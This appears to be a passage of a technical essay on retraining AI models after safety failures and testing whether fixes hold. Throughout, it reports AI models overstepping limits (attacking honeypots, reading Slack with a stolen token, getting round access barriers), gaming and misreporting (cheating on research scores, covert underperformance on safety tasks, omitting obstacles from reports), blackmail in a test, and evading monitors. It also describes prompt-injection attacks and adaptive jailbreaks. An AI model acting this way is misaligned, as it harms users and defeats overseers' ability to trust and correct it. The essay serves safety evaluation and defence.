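The attack success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points for the email tool and by about the same for the calendar tool, which the training had not covered. The effect varied widely between attacks. Against the calendar tool, random-looking text stopped working altogether, but the best attack in ordinary language still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

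The table compares two generations of Gemini, so it can't isolate the effect of the adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater capability probably reduced the improvement against ordinary-language attacks. Other changes between the generations could have increased it. Separating these effects would require testing a Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training, and the paper doesn't report results for one.

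The choice of test attacks made an even larger difference. The researchers also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers wrote that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. Holding back tools showed whether the repair carried over to new tools, but testing it against an attacker who had adapted required new attacks.

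A developer therefore has to decide how the held-back examples should differ from the training examples. Random prompts from the same collection test little more than whether the model can handle new wording. Holding back whole tasks is a harder test, and perhaps a more important one for agents. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe example policy, for flying a quadcopter and for customer-management work. The models learned both about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new ones. A low error rate on familiar tasks could therefore give a developer false confidence about safety in particular.

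### Choosing the training signal

The simplest training signal is the worked example, which is used in supervised fine-tuning. Worked examples suit failures where experts can write a good answer but the model rarely produces one. They are less suitable when experts disagree about what a good answer is, or when the examples are so alike that the model learns their style.

OpenAI needed experts and had to deal with disagreement when it retrained ChatGPT's default model for conversations about mental distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps: defining the harms, measuring them, checking the definitions with outside experts, retraining the model and changing the product, and measuring again. The company wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, to desirable and undesirable behaviour. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing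 ideal responses and others by rating the model's answers. OpenAI doesn't say which training method it used.

The first two numerical columns below compare the new model, released on October 3, 2025, with the August 15 version. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model.

| Type of conversation | Automated score, old to new | Fall in faulty answers in real use | Fall in undesired answers, by clinicians' ratings |
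|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | About 80% | 42% |

All three measures improved, which is stronger evidence than an improvement in one alone, but the size of the improvement varied widely between them. For psychosis and mania, the share of faulty answers on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with an estimated reduction of 65% in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases in which its existing models had not given ideal answers, so the old model was bound to score low. The estimate from real use is more relevant to users but less certain, because only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and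 OpenAI's detection of them includes false alarms.

OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to assess it, so a model can learn a taxonomy's mistakes and score higher for them. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. An automated score of 97% therefore can't mean that 97% of answers would satisfy any clinician who read them.

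When a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, developers can train the model on preferences between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example contains two answers to one prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Microsoft used both supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Phi-3, and put its in-house data for a particular risk into whichever form proved more effective. The two answers in a pair may differ in several ways, and the model may learn the wrong difference. If every preferred answer is a short refusal, for example, the model may learn to be brief or to refuse without learning to recognise the hazard.

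Reinforcement learning requires a way to determine whether an attempt succeeded, but nobody has to write the correct answer. That makes it useful for agents, which may take hundreds of steps before anything goes wrong. But the model may find a way to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent in the Atlas browser. The agent can click and type on the user's behalf. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. Seeing the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't.

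In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

OpenAI then uses adversarial training, in which new versions of the agent train against its best attacker. It gives priority to attacks that still succeed, so it spends little effort on those the agent already resists. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a checkpoint from this process to all Atlas users, together with stronger safeguards around the model. It can also feed attacks it observes in real use into the loop. The method's main weakness is that the agent learns to resist the attacks this particular attacker can find. OpenAI gave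 no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. The company considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Shi and colleagues' results strongly support combining such training with simpler measures. When TAP was used against the calendar tool, the warning in the prompt reduced its success rate to 10.8% even on the older Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. In this scenario, a few sentences in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate far more than the retraining did. But a general warning against revealing private information could also stop the model from sending a passport number to an airline when the user wants it to.

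#### Teaching reasons

Examples of correct behaviour may also fail to teach a model why that behaviour is correct. Anthropic encountered this with a test in which Claude models, acting as agents in a fictional scenario, resorted to blackmail. According to a secondhand account in Claw Times, training a small model to resist temptation in prompts closely resembling the test reduced the blackmail rate only from 22% to 15%. This is surprising because training on near-copies of a test should be the easiest way to improve a score on it.

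Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than training on demonstrations alone, and that doing both appears to work best. The training included documents about those principles and conversations in which the model gives good answers to difficult questions. The quality and diversity of the data were crucial. Adding tool definitions to the examples improved the results, even when the model never used the tools.

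The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test. Later work on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript in other simulated jobs. A requirement limited to blackmail would not have covered this behaviour, though the findings don't show that the blackmail training failed. A broader requirement, such as not deceiving the people an agent works for, would cover more cases but be much harder to test.

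#### Signals without labels, and removing knowledge

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way when the prompt varies, and it requires no labelled answers. It seems well suited to countering jailbreaks that depend on unusual wording. Africa and Mani tested it on models with deliberately induced faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), they report that it suppressed some faults but amplified others, especially sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Rewarding consistency does not correct a model that already flatters users consistently. Induced faults may differ from those that arise naturally, but the result is a good reason to correct sycophancy before using consistency training.

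All these methods try to change what the model does with its knowledge. A developer could instead try to remove the knowledge, for example by training the model to forget a dangerous technique. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that people may be able to restore such knowledge by retraining the model on a small dataset, and that the model may infer it again from related subjects. Removal would also be a poor fix for most agent failures, since an agent that deletes files without permission still needs to know how to delete files.

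### Ordinary data and the candidate checkpoint

Training only on attacks can teach a model to treat harmless requests as attacks too. For example, an agent that has learned to ignore every instruction in an email will fail when its user asks it to follow the directions in a colleague's message. Developers therefore also train on ordinary tasks, including harmless requests that resemble attacks.

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports that a model trained to identify cyberattacks began flagging chemical hazards and misinformation as cyberattacks too. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to recognise harmful content and then asked it whether the user was French. It still answered "yes" when shown the kinds of harm it had seen in training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both problems and only slightly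 reduced performance on the original task.

Developers have to find the right proportion of ordinary data by experiment, because too little leads to over-refusal and too much can weaken the repair. Microsoft mixed safety data with ordinary preference data in both stages of Phi-3's post-training, but the results varied greatly between models. On a public test, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful prompts and 26.4% of harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%. Llama 3, a comparable model from Meta, refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too, but these figures suggest that some developers could reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

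A developer also has to choose where to start training. Continuing from the released checkpoint is quick and keeps most of the model's behaviour, but it may hide the original fault without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which caused it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, the harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard test. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training, the model again gave harmful answers to two of the test's eight questions.

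Going back to a checkpoint from before the harmful training would avoid this problem, but developers would have to repeat all the later work and might change more behaviour. They would also need to know where the fault came from. Anthropic considered several explanations for the blackmail, including that its own behavioural training had accidentally encouraged it. According to Claw Times, the company eventually traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. If that is right, the fault dates from pre-training, and no later checkpoint would be free of it.

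Retraining produces a candidate model, and developers have good reason to produce several and compare them. Microsoft trained candidates on different mixtures of data, measured their safety and general quality, and passed only the best to its red team. A candidate can improve in the area it was retrained for and still get slightly worse in others. OpenAI's retrained model for sensitive conversations improved in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content, but its score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. Differences this small may be partly noise, and OpenAI released the model.

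The developer should add the original reports, the requirement and the rejected candidates to its configuration records, so that an investigator can later see why the developer chose this version.

### Automating the research

Trying several requirements, signals and mixtures takes a lot of researchers' time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents targeted ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code.

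Each failure had between three and five tests, and the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that scores 0.6 on two tests and 0 on the third has an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so it ranks below a method that scores 0.3 on all three. This makes it hard to score well by fitting one test's wording. When the researchers let the agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not generalise.

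They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they usually worked in conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

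For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal because the humans could not test and revise their ideas.

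The winning score was also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would average about 8 points above the true value. The result on the unseen test is therefore more convincing than the winning scores.

A monitor detected agents cheating to improve their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the automated reviewer. None of the detected attempts became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

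A smaller trial more closely resembled the retraining of a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions and rejected those that increased over-refusal or the model's awareness of being tested. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples and gave the checkpoint an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training had to serve many other purposes. The researchers also didn't test whether such improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

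Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), warn that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues answer that their problem is safer to automate because fixed tests, rather than someone's opinion of the research, determine whether a repair works. This answer is fair for sycophancy or known jailbreaks, which already have public tests.

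Using agents is less helpful for a newly discovered hazard, because the developer may have only a few transcripts, no agreed requirement and no test for the agents to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation, but they list it as future work. Until such a tool exists, people will have to decide what the transcripts have in common, and if they get this wrong, the agents will optimise for the wrong thing.

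## Testing whether the fix holds and what it broke

Before releasing a retrained model, a developer needs to know whether the retraining removed the hazard and whether it damaged anything else. Seven tests cover most of this. The developer should run them on both the retrained model and the version already in use, because a score means little without a comparison. For example, when OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model for sensitive conversations, it also ran its new mental-health tests on the August version, which came out before those tests existed.

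| Test | What the developer measures | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | Behaviour in a reconstruction of the incident | The model may have learned only that case |
| Unseen variants | Behaviour in related cases kept out of training | The variants may be too similar to the training cases |
| Adaptive attack | Success of attackers who can adjust to the new version | Real attackers may have more time or skill |
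| Old safety tests | Whether earlier repairs still work | Old attacks may be easier than current ones |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests the model refuses | The requests may not represent users' work |
| General ability | Performance in subjects such as mathematics and programming | An average can hide a loss in one subject |
| Simulated deployment | Behaviour on tasks from past traffic | Past traffic doesn't include new uses |

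### One incident, two reconstructions

OpenAI reran its paused long-running model in reconstructions of the environments where it had misbehaved, but it built a new test for the Hugging Face break-in. The agents responsible for the break-in had been working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took the hardest of these problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on this "honeypot" in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

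OpenAI had penalised cheating in Astra's training but hadn't trained it on honeypots like these, so the result is some evidence that the training generalised. The evidence is limited, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the test used only two planted services.

UK AISI reconstructed a similar failure by putting Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that malicious code would be accepted later. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out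 such simulated attacks. Because Astra was much safer than its predecessor in the honeypot test, a developer that had run only that test could have concluded that it had repaired the fault.

The measurements can also be faulty. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of known jailbreaks, but OpenAI found that grading errors explained some, though not all, of the apparent failures. According to the change log of the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. On the same day, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions. Developers therefore need to keep old versions of their tests, as they do old checkpoints, to tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or the test.

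Developers have reason to keep tests that every recent model passes. OpenAI has retired two prompt-injection tests because its models now do so well on them. Such tests can't measure further progress, but they would still show a regression, and they cost little to run.

The effect of retraining should be measured separately from the effect of the safeguards around the model. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. OpenAI normally also gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, and with that policy the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The rate fell by a factor of about 5.5 for the model alone, but by only about 2.7 for the model as users would normally have it, because the policy was already preventing many of the old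 model's mistakes.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a candidate passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of such a result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation for any number of clean trials is 3 divided by that number.

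For a jailbreak, a 1% limit on the failure rate is weak because attackers can retry, as they can against Fable 5's new classifier. To keep an attacker who makes 100 attempts below a 1% chance of success, the failure rate must be under about 1 in 10,000. Establishing that would take roughly 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent, and generated variants seldom are. If 300 prompts consist of 30 rewordings of each of ten methods, the developer has tested only ten methods. Using 10 instead of 300 in the formula gives an upper limit of about 26% on the share of similar methods that would work.

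One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests allows repeated attempts. Attackers converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its answers, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. The number of attempts also affects Astra's results on prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, down from 27.0%. The two tests used different attacks, so one figure can't be calculated from the other, but the 8.5% is more useful to a business deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

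Regressions are also hard to detect in small samples. If a model had a billion harmless conversations a day, an increase in over-refusal from 2% to 3% would affect 10 million of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would have to test each version on about 3,800 harmless requests. If the developer makes 100 such comparisons between two equally good models, about five will appear significant by chance. OpenAI noted that a slight fall in Astra's score on hateful images was not statistically significant, which is a reason to collect more data before deciding whether the model got worse.

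### Attackers who adjust to the repair

A developer usually tests a repair against attacks that existed before it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The defences added instructions to the prompt, filtered inputs or outputs, or retrained the model.

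The researchers developed new attacks for each defence. Each automated method repeatedly proposed attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results, and used the scores to write better attacks. The methods included reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising prompts. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

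The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and between them the human attackers beat every defence they faced. The near-zero success rates originally reported were correct for the attacks tested, but those attacks were not designed for the defence they were used against. Shi and colleagues had found the same pattern in Gemini 2.5, which resisted most attacks written for its predecessor and did far worse against new ones.

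The researchers could make many attempts for each success, and some of their methods used information an outsider wouldn't have, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten attempts on a commercial product would work. The study still shows why a developer has to let its testers attack the repaired version before releasing it.

For Astra, OpenAI kept some of its automated attackers out of training. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that supplied no training data, and OpenAI describes the attackers in its conversational test as quite different from those used in training. This helps detect a model that has only learned the habits of one attacker. The comparison with older models exaggerates the improvement because the attackers generated the fixed prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier versions of GPT.

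### Replaying past traffic

All these tests use situations chosen for their difficulty, so they don't measure how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. To estimate that, OpenAI replays old conversations with the new model. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the range of conversations people had held with GPT-5.2 Thinking to forecast how often the new model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, even without other safeguards. It forecast that 99.9534% would comply, which means about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

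Agents are harder to replay because their actions change the files and services they work with. OpenAI therefore simulated internal use of Astra in Codex, its coding agent. It began with 54,218 past tasks for which it could recover the conversation and the state of the workspace. It removed the last assistant turn from each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Whenever a model used a tool, a language model simulated the tool's response, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed workspace. A monitor then graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

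Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, without asking for permission.

Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than the 73 that GPT-5.6 Sol received (0.135%). If the flags are independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, but by the 3-divided-by-n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks. Flags for searching for credentials became more common with Astra, which the overall reduction doesn't show.

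OpenAI tested the simulation's realism by showing GPT-5.6 Sol an original trajectory and a simulated one and asking which was real. Sol chose the simulated Astra trajectory 42.6% of the time; a perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. This is a good result for realism, but it doesn't measure the forecast's accuracy. That would require comparing the simulated flag rate of 0.063% with the rate once employees were using Astra, and the card's account of the simulation doesn't include that comparison. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, checked their forecasts of rare behaviour against larger samples.

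The simulation also can't show whether Astra's own actions over several hours would have led it to misbehave, because another model often wrote the earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI's employees use Codex differently from its customers, and the company treats the result mainly as evidence about internal risk. The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and other tests found that Astra's was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The drop in flags could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

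### Damage in unrelated places

Retraining a language model can damage behavior far removed from the intended change, where engineers don't normally look first for side effects. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code that didn't warn the user about the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

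In a control experiment, the training code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. That training didn't produce the broader change, so the model in the original experiment had apparently learned something about the intentions behind the code, even though all the examples concerned programming. A regression suite restricted to programming would have missed most of the damage.

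Later work found a similar effect in training closer to what developers do in practice. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training where such cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage in other situations. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of runs.

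Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. A developer that uses only conversations to repair a fault and test the repair may therefore miss that the fault remains elsewhere. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misalignment, which again suggests that the model learns from what an action implies as well as from the action itself.

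Researchers in both studies set up conditions that would teach a model bad behaviour. Safety retraining is meant to improve a model's behaviour, so its risk comes from errors in the examples or rewards. For example, a reward that favours answers that look compliant may teach the model only to look compliant.

If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour, the model can reduce the penalty by behaving better or by hiding the behaviour from the monitor. Alerts fall in either case, so the developer should judge the result with a method that played no part in training. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, recounts that after Astra's release, OpenAI found that the model did worse on some tasks presented as safety research, often without openly refusing. Inc. Russia reports that the company also found a grader that had favoured covert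 refusal over open refusal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the most public regressions came from an ordinary update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

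The new model was sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, endorsed users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. People soon posted examples, including one in which it applauded a user for stopping their medication. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

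OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others the old, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions.

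The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because its users judged the model by roughly the same standard as the new reward, which was whether they liked the answers. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. A useful test needed a measure that didn't depend on users liking the answers, such as whether the model assesses a business plan differently when the user presents it as their own and when they present it as a rival's.

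OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the worst of the model's sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to add sycophancy to its deployment tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative. The second change is probably more important, because it may allow testers to stop a release over a fault that has no test yet.

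### When the model recognises the test

Every result so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption has become weaker as models have got better at recognising tests. Suppose that a model takes a harmful action 10% of the time, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 30% of tests, the measured rate is

(1 − 0.3) × 10% = 7%.

Now suppose retraining leaves the tendency unchanged but makes the model suspicious in 90% of tests. The measured rate falls to 1%, so the developer appears to have removed six-sevenths of the problem.

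OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models' growing awareness of their situation may have affected these results, and that rare but serious failures remained.

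Models now often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its environment would be graded. Apollo, which specialises in testing for deception, later had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

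Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is realistic, which is a strong argument for replaying actual traffic. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's trajectories, a far lower rate than in Apollo's tests but higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. However, this check depends on the models writing their suspicions down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and can do more without written reasoning, so OpenAI may not have excluded every task where Astra recognised the test.

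A model can also look worse in a test because it suspects the test isn't real. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. UK AISI was still investigating this. Mistaking a real environment for a simulation would itself be a hazard, and UK AISI pointed out that in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly declared parts of their environment to be simulated before taking harmful actions.

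### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In September 2026, these tests led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks.

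Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that gets an "access denied" message can stop, ask the user, or look for another way in. Training that rewards only finished tasks encourages the agent to look for another way in. In OpenAI's test of this situation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and the original GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A model that stopped at every obstacle would score 0% but be of little use, so developers need to measure laziness alongside obedience, much as they measure over-refusal alongside refusal.

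OpenAI kept the base model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to investigate the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter process, with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. The company also said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and acknowledged that this slows releases.

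GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month, nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, 2026). Its general ability had clearly improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

The safety results were more mixed. Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have decided it could accept what remained. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better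 at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become less trustworthy and the models more capable. That inference is reasonable, though nobody knows how much to adjust the scores.

OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it responded by adjusting the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. If the models now refuse sooner, as the context implies, a jailbreak would have to push them further before they produced anything dangerous, but they would not necessarily be harder to push. Mowshowitz thinks the adjustment only partly made up for the regression, and he wishes OpenAI were more curious about why scores fell. An explanation would help OpenAI, since the same cause could weaken its next model too.

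Functional safety engineers would call the adjustment both a compensating measure and a further modification. A stricter boundary may block requests from a chemistry teacher or a programmer fixing a security flaw, so over-refusal tests run before the adjustment don't describe the model people receive. OpenAI would have to rerun them on the final version.

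## How much operating evidence survives a retraining

OpenAI can repeat its tests on an adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the two months in which people used GPT-6 Astra. By the time a developer replaces a model, users may have held billions of conversations with it, far more than any test contains. That record is worth using, since the new version often shares most of its training with the old one. But the conversations were all with the old version, so the developer needs an argument that the record applies to the new one.

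### Proven in use

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when a long record of operation shows that dangerous faults in it are unlikely. The argument appeals to plant owners who want to install a device not designed to a safety standard. If a valve controller has met 3 million demands without a dangerous failure, the 3-divided-by-n rule gives a 95% upper limit of one failure per million demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

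The rule treats the record as a sample of one item's behaviour, so the device the owner wants to install must be the same as the one in the record. Engineers can tolerate some difference between mechanical valves because small changes usually have small effects, but one altered line of software can change the result for every input.

The conditions of use must also match. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao) treats "proven in use" as a claim about how a system will behave in a particular environment. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Ariane V rocket, which reused the inertial platform of Ariane IV. The platform's software had worked on Ariane IV, but Ariane V flew a different path and broke up within a minute of its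 first launch in 1996.

A retrained model doesn't meet the first condition, and an unchanged model may not meet the second if the developer starts using it for always-on agents. However, part of the operating record describes the users instead of the model. If one request in 50,000 is for help with a weapon, that proportion will probably be similar after a retraining, because mostly the same people are asking. But the developer can't assume the new model will give that help as rarely as the old one did.

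### When the new version is probably better

Regulators sometimes accept a comparison with an older product in place of a complete new record. In the United States, a medical device can get simplified approval if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues calculated how much evidence such a comparison provides. They express the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one as a probability, and then update it with test results.

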